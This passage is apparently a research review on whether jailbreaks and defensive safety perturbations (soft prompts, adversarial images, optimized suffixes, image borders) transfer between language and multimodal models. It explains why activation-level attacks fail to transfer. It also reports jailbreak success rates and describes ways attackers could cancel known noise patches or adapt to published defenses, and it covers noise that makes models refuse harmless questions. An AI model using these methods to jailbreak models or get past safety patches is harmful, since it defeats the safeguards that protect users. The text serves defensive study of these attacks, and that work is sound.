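$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy $Qw$. If the rotation is random, $R$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the change may well have the opposite of its intended effect. Its average size is approximately

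$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

Many language models with seven or eight billion weights have activation vectors with 4,096 numbers. With $H = 4{,}096$, the formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{3.1416 \times 4{,}096}} \approx 0.0125,$$

so about 1.2% of the effect carries over on average. A general bound in the paper implies that the chance of even 10% carrying over, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

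The calculation assumes that two networks compute identical functions and differ only by a random rotation. Real networks differ in other ways, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, and related networks may be much better aligned than a random rotation would make them. The 1.2% therefore shows how badly transfer can fail when nothing aligns two models' activations, but it does not predict the result for any particular pair.

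### Experiments with classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack in one system by training ten ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, differing only in their random seeds. They then optimized perturbations that made a classifier label images of one class as another. They added some perturbations to the pixels and others to the activations at one of several layers.

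The pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the optimization. The activation perturbations were just as successful on the source networks but mostly failed on the others. Neither optimizing on up to seven networks nor using larger perturbations helped. Perturbations at the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' activations had not yet diverged much.

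One weakness of this comparison is its perturbation limits, which ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit would allow changes of 64 levels out of 255. The perturbations could then have contained visible parts of the new class, which any good classifier would recognize. Earlier work with much smaller perturbations also found transfer between classifiers, so the general result does not depend on this experiment.

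Gupta and colleagues tested transfer between language models with soft prompts, which are learned vectors that enter the model in place of word vectors but need not correspond to any word. They optimized soft prompts of 80 vectors to jailbreak one model, then inserted them into other models whose vectors have the same length. The eight models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The soft prompts' success varied widely even on the models they were optimized on, and they almost always failed on the others.

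Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved it at several points during training, which gave them 13 versions, including the original. Many soft prompts optimized on one version worked equally well on another.

They then compared the models' activations on 100 ordinary texts. The average cosine similarity between two models' vectors for the same text was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for models from different developers. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) separated the two groups less clearly. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions, but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for models from different developers.

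CKA and cosine similarity can disagree because rotating all of a model's vectors together changes their cosine similarity to another model's vectors but not their CKA. A pair of models with high CKA and near-zero cosine similarity may be close to the situation in the proof, with similar content stored in different directions. The neighbor measure in the work on converging representations also ignores rotations, so two models could score perfectly on it and still respond to the same activation change in unrelated ways. Similarity up to a rotation can be enough for an input attack to transfer, which fits Angell and colleagues' finding that text jailbreaks transfer well between models whose representations have similar neighbors.

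### Where multimodal models stop matching

Gupta and colleagues next tested adversarial text suffixes on 16 Prismatic models. They optimized each suffix on two models and tried it on the other 14, with no image in the input. Some suffixes produced harmful answers to every request on a model they had not been optimized for, while others had no effect on certain models. Transfer tended to be stronger between models with the same language model. The image encoder seemed to make little difference, as expected when the input has no image.

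To find out why images transfer less easily, the researchers passed 100 CIFAR-10 pictures through the multimodal models and compared the activations at three points: after the encoder, after the projector and in the last layer of the language model. After the projector, no two models had similar vectors for the same picture, as measured by cosine similarity. In the last layer, models that shared a language model had very similar vectors again. The projectors had evidently learned to represent pictures differently, but the language model could still extract much the same information from them.

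This would explain why an image jailbreak fails to transfer even when both the encoder and the language model match. The perturbation depends on how one projector maps the encoder's output, and another projector maps the same output differently. This dependence is also consistent with images failing to transfer between models that differed only in whether the projector was first trained alone.

Gupta and colleagues also tested attacks that skipped the encoder and projector. They took the vectors that a projector produces for an image, optimized them directly to jailbreak the language model, and inserted them into other models. These attacks did transfer. The researchers conclude that the projectors prevent transfer and that the language models are similar enough to allow it. But Prismatic models that share a language model contain fine-tuned versions of the same network. If the successful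 targets had the same language model as the source, this result may only repeat what the fine-tuned Llama models showed, rather than establish that unrelated language models are similar enough for attacks to transfer.

### Why pixels might not count as input

One objection to this explanation is that pixels are also input, and two multimodal models can receive exactly the same ones. If the models computed the same function, the proof would guarantee perfect transfer for images too. Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the true data for the language model, while an image acts more like a direct change to its activations, which they compare to a brain implant. The comparison suits models like LLaVA, whose language model learned from text before a projector began to supply it with vectors that correspond to no word.

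But the comparison alone does not resolve the objection. Suppose two models have the same encoder. If the second projector's output were a rotated version of the first's, and the second language model compensated for exactly that rotation, the image would transfer even though the activations differed, just as it would if the models had converged completely. Misaligned vectors after the projector are therefore not enough to prevent transfer. For transfer to fail, the complete models, from pixels to answer, must also respond differently to the perturbed image.

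Training pushes multimodal models to give sensible answers about ordinary pictures, so they have to respond similarly to changes that turn one ordinary picture into another. It does little to make them respond similarly to the unusual changes in an optimized image. It also does not usually teach them to connect such changes with refusing or complying, because most of their safety training uses text. Image classifiers, by contrast, all learn to connect pixel patterns directly with the same labels. This difference would explain why pixel attacks transfer between classifiers but jailbreak images do not transfer between multimodal models. The explanation is inferred from the experiments, and no one has tested it directly.

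An optimized text suffix is also unlike anything in ordinary training data, yet it transfers more often. One reason may be that the attacker has to build it from existing tokens. Each model has seen these tokens in many contexts and has learned similar associations from similar text. Soft prompts, which aren't limited to existing tokens, transfer poorly. But transferring them also means moving vectors directly from one model's coordinates into another's, so either difference could explain the failure.

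An experiment with a defensive soft prompt could distinguish between these two explanations. Researchers could train the prompt to increase refusals in one model, use the vectors of ordinary words to estimate a rotation between the two models' embedding spaces, and apply the rotated prompt to the second model. If it increased refusals there too, the mismatch in coordinates would have been the main obstacle. If it didn't, the restriction to real tokens would probably matter more.

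Chameleon is a harder case for the theory because it converts images into tokens and learned from them alongside text from the start. Its images should therefore count as data at least as much as its words do, but they did not transfer either. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models in that experiment also represented images too differently, though they did not measure this. The experiment is inconclusive anyway because the images were weak and the target was resistant.

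Transfer may also depend on how researchers optimize the image. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report that images transfer better when optimized with added constraints, and they attribute earlier failures to images that overfitted to one source model.

### Spoiling what a model sees and steering what it says

Jailbreak images failed to transfer, while Malik and colleagues found that some perturbations do transfer between models with related encoders. These findings are largely compatible because the perturbations had to achieve different things. Malik and colleagues tested untargeted attacks, which only make the correct answer less likely, so any wrong caption counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model produce a particular answer. A jailbreak image is closer to a targeted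 attack, since it has to steer the model toward useful answers to whatever harmful request comes with it.

The rotation argument shows why ruining a model's description of a picture is so much easier than steering the model toward a wanted answer. A rotation changes a vector's direction but not its length. Suppose a perturbation changes the source model's activations by a vector of length 10 that points exactly toward the wanted answer. In a target model whose activations are randomly rotated in 4,096 dimensions, the change still has length 10, which may be plenty to ruin the description. But the part that points toward or away from the wanted answer has an average length of only about 0.12. A shared encoder may therefore be enough for the perturbations of Malik and colleagues but not for a jailbreak image.

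Adversarial images do sometimes transfer between models. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), a reproduction of earlier work on adversarial images, reports that targeted attacks transfer notably better between models with similar encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and that results vary drastically between other models. But InstructBLIP's developers built it by further training BLIP-2, so the two models share much more than an encoder. This result may be closer to the partial transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues saw between models with the same starting weights.

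Even spoiling can fail when the encoders differ. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) compared which parts of an image matter most to different models. One encoder responded to several regions of a picture, while another responded mainly to a few small patches. The regions that mattered most to an encoder also differed from those LLaVA relied on to write its answer. A perturbation can thus greatly change the encoder's output in places that have little influence on the answer.

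Gupta and colleagues use similar distinctions to explain why harmful images did transfer in some studies. Some of those images contained visible content, such as typed words, which any capable model can read. Others only had to make a model's language more toxic, or only had to work for one request. It is harder to create a universal image that makes a model comply with any harmful request. Gupta and colleagues do not know which of these differences matters most.

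Safety perturbations fall between the two goals. When the picture is an optimized attack, the defender may only need to disrupt the attack, as UniGuard's noise seems to do on LLaVA. When the picture contains a harmful request in plain type, the perturbation has to steer the model toward refusal. That is probably easier than a jailbreak, because the model's developers have already trained it to refuse and it can do so in many ways. Steering still depends on how the target model interprets the image, and the DAVSP border added very little in such cases.

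### Safety text that transfers

Two 2024 papers showed that optimized text can transfer as a defense between language models that received no images. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) optimized a 20-token suffix on Llama-2-7B and added it to requests for other models. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a 15-token prefix, which it optimized on two versions of Vicuna for tests on commercial models.

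Both groups tested their text against PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request in ordinary language. They also tested simpler defenses that need no optimization. In the table, the simple defense is a few example conversations for the suffix and a handwritten reminder to behave responsibly for the prefix. The figures are attack success rates in percent:

| Optimized text | Target model | No defense | Simple defense | Optimized text |
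|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix from Llama-2 | Vicuna | 82 | 27 | 16 |
| Suffix from Llama-2 | Qwen | 68 | 16 | 4 |
| Suffix from Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | 76 | 8 | 6 |
| Suffix from Llama-2 | GPT-4 | 50 | 10 | 6 |
| Prefix from Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 63 | 9 | 5 |
| Prefix from Vicuna | GPT-4 | 34 | 4 | 2 |

The reductions are large, but the simple defenses achieve most of them. On the commercial models, the optimized text added only 2 to 4 points, about as much as the DAVSP border added on the models it was transferred to. On Vicuna and Qwen, where the simple defense left more room for improvement, the suffix added 11 and 12 points.

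The prefix was slightly safer than the reminder and preserved much more of the models' ordinary ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation skills scored out of 10, GPT-3.5 scored 8.39 with no defense, 8.06 with the prefix and 5.57 with the reminder. GPT-4 scored 9.32, 8.77 and 6.28. Mo and colleagues had included 100 harmless questions in the optimization to preserve this ability.

The largest apparent gain comes from tests on open models. A prefix optimized on Llama-3-8B reduced the success rate of optimized attack suffixes on Vicuna-7B from 92% to 2%, while the handwritten reminder left it at 92%. If these figures are right, the transferred prefix lowered the rate by 90 percentage points more than the reminder did. But the reminder's reported rates on Vicuna are identical to those with no defense for all five attacks, which would be a surprising coincidence. Few-shot examples, another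 simple defense, reduced the rate to 12%, so the prefix's advantage over them was 10 points.

Transfer was also less reliable on other tests. Against handwritten jailbreaks, Zhou and colleagues' suffix lowered attack success on Vicuna only from 79% to 70%, although they had included such jailbreaks in the optimization. On HarmBench, a broader collection of harmful requests, it lowered the average success rate of six attacks on GPT-4 from 19.2% to 15.7%. The success rate of PAIR, one of the six, fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%, compared with a drop from 50% to 6% in the first test. Since both tests used PAIR, the difference may be due to HarmBench's broader range of requests, to how the two benchmarks judge answers, or to both.

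Zhou and colleagues think their suffix transfers because it strengthens a tendency to refuse that models already have. Optimizing it took about one-eighth as much computation as optimizing an attack suffix. They suggest that Vicuna responded less well because it had received little safety training. This may explain why safety text transfers between models with strong safety training. But safety images can rely on the same tendency, so this tendency alone does not explain why text should transfer better than images.

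The optimized strings can evidently transfer between models without having a meaning that people recognize. Mo and colleagues describe their prefix as garbled characters. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a model remarked on an apparent typing error at the end of the user's message, then correctly answered the question about cats. Models trained on similar text may share associations with odd strings as well as with sentences. This fits Mo and colleagues' observation that prefixes transferred better between Llama-2 and Llama-3 than between less closely related models.

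Not every optimized string transfers, as UniGuard's suffix showed on InstructBLIP. That suffix and the one Zhou and colleagues transferred to GPT-4 were each optimized on a single source model, but for different goals. A model can satisfy UniGuard's goal by producing nonsense. Zhou and colleagues trained their suffix to make refusals more likely, and most of the target models had already learned to refuse.

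## What each explanation implies for defenders and attackers

Defenders and attackers can both try to influence a model they cannot inspect by optimizing an image on an open model and hoping it transfers. The defender needs only a refusal, which safety training favors, while an attacker who wants a jailbreak needs accurate, useful help with a harmful request. Defenses might therefore transfer more easily than attacks.

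### Causing refusal and causing compliance

The defender may have an advantage, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the target model refuses any request whose refusal score is above zero. A harmful request that just gets through might score −1, and one that the model firmly refuses might score 5. If an image changes scores by 10 on the source model and 12% of the effect carries over, it changes them by 1.2 on the target. A defender's image would raise the first score to 0.2, which is enough for the model to refuse, while an attacker's image would lower the second only to 3.8, so the model would still refuse. Even if an attacker's image did push the score below zero, the model's answer might be useless to the attacker.

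The example assumes that the image pushes the target in the intended direction, which is far from certain if the two models store information differently. An attacker can also pick a request that the target barely refuses, and then the attacker and the defender need pushes of about the same size.

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured how much harder it is to make a model produce chosen content than to disturb its answer. They optimized images to make four open models include a chosen phrase in their replies to harmless questions. The images noticeably changed 66.4% of the replies, but only 0.756% contained anything related to the phrase. Because Liu and Lao optimized the images on these same models, the gap reflects the difficulty of each goal rather than how well it transfers. They suspect that part of the gap comes from their method, which converts each optimized image into faint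 noise for ordinary photographs and loses specific content in the process.

In *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested refusal directly, rather than disturbed answers, by optimizing noise that makes models refuse harmless questions about ordinary photographs. They present this as an attack in which a company posts such pictures online to make its competitors' products seem to malfunction. They fitted the noise to each photograph and limited it to 8/255. Even without knowing the user's question in advance, they made the four source models refuse between 81% and 93% of the time on average.

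The noise hardly worked on any other model. With questions unrelated to the picture, noise made for LLaVA-1.5 caused refusals 8% of the time on Qwen-VL-Chat and 1% on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. In a test with ten pictures, Shao and colleagues optimized the noise on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat together. Those three models refused 80% to 90% of the time, but InstructBLIP never did, although it has the same type of vision encoder as MiniGPT-4.

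Refusal is therefore not so easy to trigger that any optimized noise will do it. But this test is harder than making a safety patch work, because a model is normally far from refusing a harmless question about a photograph. A weak effect could still be enough to make the target model refuse harmful requests that it almost refuses already. That would be consistent with the small gains from the DAVSP border on other models.

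The defender's supposed advantage also faces a more basic objection. A patch that raises refusals of all kinds achieves little. Refusing only harmful requests is a much narrower goal, and a fixed image cannot achieve it unless the target model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Measuring selective refusal

A test of selective refusal needs harmful and harmless requests that otherwise resemble each other. *DUAL-Bench* contains 1,200 such pairs. Each harmful image shows a typed instruction, and its harmless partner shows the same sentence with the dangerous words replaced. Let $H$ be the percentage of harmful requests that the target refuses and $B$ the percentage of harmless ones. The selective gain of a patch over a control is then

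$$(H_{\text{patch}} - H_{\text{control}}) - (B_{\text{patch}} - B_{\text{control}}).$$

Some researchers prefer a single score. *Steering to Say No* (2026), a study of models that refuse chosen topics, uses the MB-Score. With $H$ and $B$ as fractions instead of percentages, it is

$$\text{MB-Score} = \frac{2H(1-B)}{H + (1-B)}.$$

The score is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, and 0 for a model that refuses everything. Here are both measures for some invented results:

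| Defense | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Selective gain (points) | MB-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety sentence alone | 70 | 5 | – | 0.81 |
| Sentence and patch A | 90 | 5 | 20 | 0.92 |
| Sentence and patch B | 90 | 25 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Refusing everything | 100 | 100 | −65 | 0.00 |

Patch B increases both kinds of refusal by 20 points, so the gap between them doesn't change, yet the MB-Score rises slightly. The selective gain shows this problem but is hard to interpret when the control already refuses nearly all harmful requests. Researchers should report both refusal rates whichever summary they choose.

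Defenders also need a reliable way to recognize refusals. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) detects refusals of harmless questions using a list of phrases from the VLGuard benchmark. The list includes "self-care" and "harm reduction", which also occur in helpful answers, so the measured refusal rates are upper bounds. A patch that makes answers more cautious but no less helpful would look worse than it is. In another test, the study uses a language model to judge from the image, question and answer whether the answer gives the help requested.

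Models can also answer with a warning instead of simply refusing or complying. In *DUAL-Bench*, models are asked to describe images that contain harmful instructions. The best response describes the image and warns about its content, while a plain refusal counts as a failure because the description itself is allowed. GPT-4.1 was highly selective, refusing 70.4% of the harmful images and only 0.6% of the harmless ones, but it gave the preferred response just 0.2% of the time. GPT-5-Nano did best of the 18 models, at 12.9%. A patch trained to produce stock refusals would probably make such responses even rarer.

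### What to expect from a borrowed patch

Zhang and colleagues describe a defender that offers a service based on someone else's model and can reach that model only through an interface. This company would need to train a patch on an open model, then apply it to the model behind its service without further adjustment. How well it can expect the patch to work depends on why patches transfer.

If models share fragile patterns, the company should choose source models trained on similar data with similar methods, and optimize the patch on several of them so that it depends less on the quirks of any one model. Even then, the gain would vary between targets. Attackers could expect similar results, because a pattern that makes refusal more likely when strengthened should make it less likely when reversed.

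Suppose instead that patches transfer because capable models represent inputs in similar ways. The company cannot measure how similar its source model's representations are to the target's, because that requires the target's activations. It could make them more similar by training the source model on the target's answers to harmless questions, as distillation did in work on text jailbreaks. An attacker with access to the same interface could do this too.

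If shared components explain transfer, the results would be much less gradual. A patch might work well on models that share components with the source model and hardly at all on others. The developers of most commercial models do not disclose their components, so the company could find out whether a patch works on a given model only by testing it. An attacker who targets products built on open models has an easier task because those models' components are public.

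If readable text and general disturbance explain most of the transfer, the company should start with a well-written safety sentence and add learned pixels only if they work better than random pixels on the target model. Pixel attacks would be easy to disrupt, but harmful requests written as readable text would work on many models. Neither attackers nor defenders would gain much from optimizing images on an open model.

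These expectations would change as developers build models differently:

| Reason for transfer | If encoders become robust | If models become more alike | If early fusion replaces separate encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile patterns | Faint patches and faint attacks both weaken | Both transfer better if the models learn the same patterns | Unclear, and may depend on whether refusal training includes images |
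| Similar representations | Small pixel changes move the representations less | Both transfer better | Both may transfer better, since no projector stands between image and language model |
| Shared parts | Old patches and attacks may fail on the new encoder | Little change unless the models also share parts | Only models with a common ancestor share a weakness |
| Text and disturbance | Text works as before, and there are fewer pixel attacks to disrupt | Little change | Text works as before |

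Most of the table is inference, but there is direct evidence that robust encoders weaken attacks. Malik and colleagues trained multimodal models around encoders pretrained on adversarially altered images. Under strong attacks, these models scored an average of 28 CIDEr points higher on captions than models in which earlier robust encoders had been inserted without retraining the other components. Their accuracy on questions about images was 11.7% higher.

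An encoder that responds less to small malicious changes should also respond less to small protective ones. A defender who installs one may lose the benefit of a safety perturbation, but would also have fewer attacks to stop. A border like DAVSP's might keep more of its effect because its pixels can take any value, while robust training usually covers only small changes. Robust encoders offer no obvious protection against a harmful request in plain type, because they should process it as well as any other text.

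For early fusion, the main evidence is the inconclusive Chameleon experiment, which says little about a future in which most models have this design.

### Whether a patch must stay secret

Oh and colleagues assume that only developers and administrators can see the full prompt that UniGuard produces. Zhang and colleagues likewise design DAVSP to defend against attackers who can send requests and read answers but know nothing else about the system.

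Secrecy matters especially for noise that a defender adds to every picture. An attacker who knows the noise $\delta$ can subtract it from an image $x$ in advance. The defender then adds it back, and the model receives

$$(x - \delta) + \delta = x,$$

except where a color value would fall outside the permitted range. A border cannot be canceled so easily because the defender adds it around the picture, where the attacker has no control over the pixels. But someone who knows the border can still include it when designing an attack.

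A borrowed patch is also harder to keep secret than one trained on a private model. The source model is public, and the training code often is too, so an attacker can train similar patches. These would not match the defender's exactly, since many perturbations can reach nearly the same loss. But if a patch transfers well between models, an attack that defeats it on an open model may also defeat it on the protected one, which makes the open model more useful for testing attacks.

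In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses, including the optimized suffix of Zhou and colleagues, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A high resist rate against a fixed set of attacks therefore shows only how well a patch works against people who have not tried to get around it. Such a patch has some value, since many misusers will make little effort, but defenders should not rely on it against determined attackers.

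### Resizing, compression and model updates

Even without an attacker, the image that reaches the model may differ from the one the defender sent. Suppose a service halves the width and height of a picture by averaging each block of two by two pixels. If the four noise values in a block are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, their average has standard deviation

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{4}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}.$$

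A fine checkerboard pattern would disappear entirely, while larger areas of one color would survive.

Such a reduction may be one reason Liu and Lao's images changed none of BLIP-2's 2,205 answers. BLIP-2 was the only one of their four models that shrank the images from 448 to 224 pixels a side. It also compresses each picture into only 32 vectors, and Liu and Lao did not test the possible causes separately.

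Random changes can be just as destructive. Shao and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to their altered photographs, which reduced LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate from above 90% to almost zero. The same noise lowered its accuracy on clean photographs from 92% to about 80%. The published safety patches may be harder to erase because UniGuard's noise could be two to eight times as large as theirs, and DAVSP's border has no limit.

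Commercial services have their own rules for resizing images. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, most older Claude models receive a smaller copy of any image with a side longer than 1,568 pixels, while the limit for Claude 4.7 and later is 2,576 pixels. A 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot shrinks to 1456 by 819 for the older models and keeps its size for the newer ones. Anthropic also pads images on the right and bottom until each side is a multiple of 28 pixels, which can leave an empty strip outside a learned border.

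OpenAI's rules for resizing images also differ by model. By default, OpenAI shrinks a 2048 by 2048 pixel image to 1600 by 1600 for GPT-5.4 but leaves it unchanged for GPT-5.5. A company that switched between these models would therefore change the scale at which the model receives its patch.

A defender could avoid resizing the patch by first shrinking each picture to the size used in training. For LLaVA-1.5 that is 336 pixels square, well below Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits, but the target model would then lose details it could have used. Enlarging the patch to fit the picture preserves those details but stretches the learned pattern. The pattern would also line up differently with the squares into which the model divides the image, which measure 14 pixels a side in LLaVA-1.5, 28 in Claude and 32 in many of OpenAI's models.

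Compression is easier to handle. Anthropic warns that formats such as JPEG can introduce artifacts, particularly after repeated compression. A defender can add the patch after the user uploads the picture and send the result in a lossless format such as PNG. This isn't possible in Shao and colleagues' use case, because their altered photographs have to survive whatever websites and users do to them.

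A model update can change the weights, the encoder or the safety training, so a defender needs to retest the safety perturbation after each update. Jailbreak images lost much of their effect after further training of the same model, and a safety perturbation could fade in the same way. The retest has to include the control, which is the safety sentence alone, because the updated model may respond to it differently.

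Small gains are expensive to verify. If a model resists a share $p$ of harmful requests and the two test runs are independent, a standard error of $s$ for the patch gain requires about

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)}{s^2}$$

requests per run. For $p = 0.9$ and a standard error of one point, that is 1,800 requests. A test with 500 could easily miss the loss of a gain as small as the ones DAVSP showed on other models.

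### One encoder in many products

In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) argue that multimodal models inherit weaknesses from the pretrained encoders they contain. If so, a weakness found in a widely reused encoder could affect many products, including those from companies that have never worked together.

The risk from a shared encoder depends on the attacker's goal. Perturbations made with only an encoder have disrupted several models that contain it, so sharing one can be a weakness when the attacker just wants wrong answers. That would be a problem for services that use these models to describe or moderate pictures. Jailbreaks need models to share more than the encoder in order to transfer, and so did the noise that Shao and colleagues trained to cause refusals. If a company replaces only the language model, old jailbreak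 images may therefore stop working while the system remains open to disruption.

The encoder's supplier can also fix the problem for many products at once by releasing a more robust version. But Malik and colleagues achieved an improvement by training the whole multimodal model around a robust encoder, which suggests that each developer would still have work to do. Products with no parts in common can also share a weakness to readable text, and a better encoder does not remove that weakness.

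### Safety training and classifiers as alternatives

Developers who control a model's weights can train it to refuse harmful requests instead of adding a patch. Oh and colleagues compared UniGuard with a version of LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned on VLGuard's safety data. Attacks with unrestricted images succeeded 33.42% of the time on the fine-tuned model, about 8 percentage points more often than with UniGuard's noise and optimized suffix. The fine-tuned model answered 80.7% of ordinary A-OKVQA questions correctly, about a point lower than with the same UniGuard setup. UniGuard had an advantage because its noise was optimized against the same kind of attack, while VLGuard's data mainly train a model to recognize harmful content.

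Developers can also train a model directly against optimized attacks. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) does this by altering the vectors that enter the language model. Optimizing images during training instead required considerably more computation and did not make the model noticeably more resistant to attacks, so safety training need not involve altering pixels. A company without access to the model's weights cannot train it this way.

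A company that reaches a model only through an interface can still check the requests and answers. When a model classifies its own answer as unsafe, ECSO replaces the image with a written description and tries again. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-13B, ECSO alone reached a resist rate of 80.8% on FigStep, only 3.4 points below DAVSP, and did not lower the model's MME score for ordinary ability. Because ECSO works through prompts, such a company could use it, though it would have to send extra requests.

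A separate classifier can examine the picture before the model answers. *GuardAlign*, a 2026 method, uses CLIP to detect unsafe regions of an image and then increases the model's attention to a written safety instruction. It reduced unsafe answers by up to 39% on the SPA-VL benchmark, and accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 78.51% to 79.21%. An outside company could run the detector, but it would need access to the model's internals to change the model's attention.

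These defenses can also work together. When Zhang and colleagues added the DAVSP border to every image and then ran ECSO, the resist rate on FigStep reached 94.2%, about 13 points higher than with ECSO alone. However, they trained that border on the model it protected. A border trained on a different model would have to show a similar gain on its target to be worth the added overhead.
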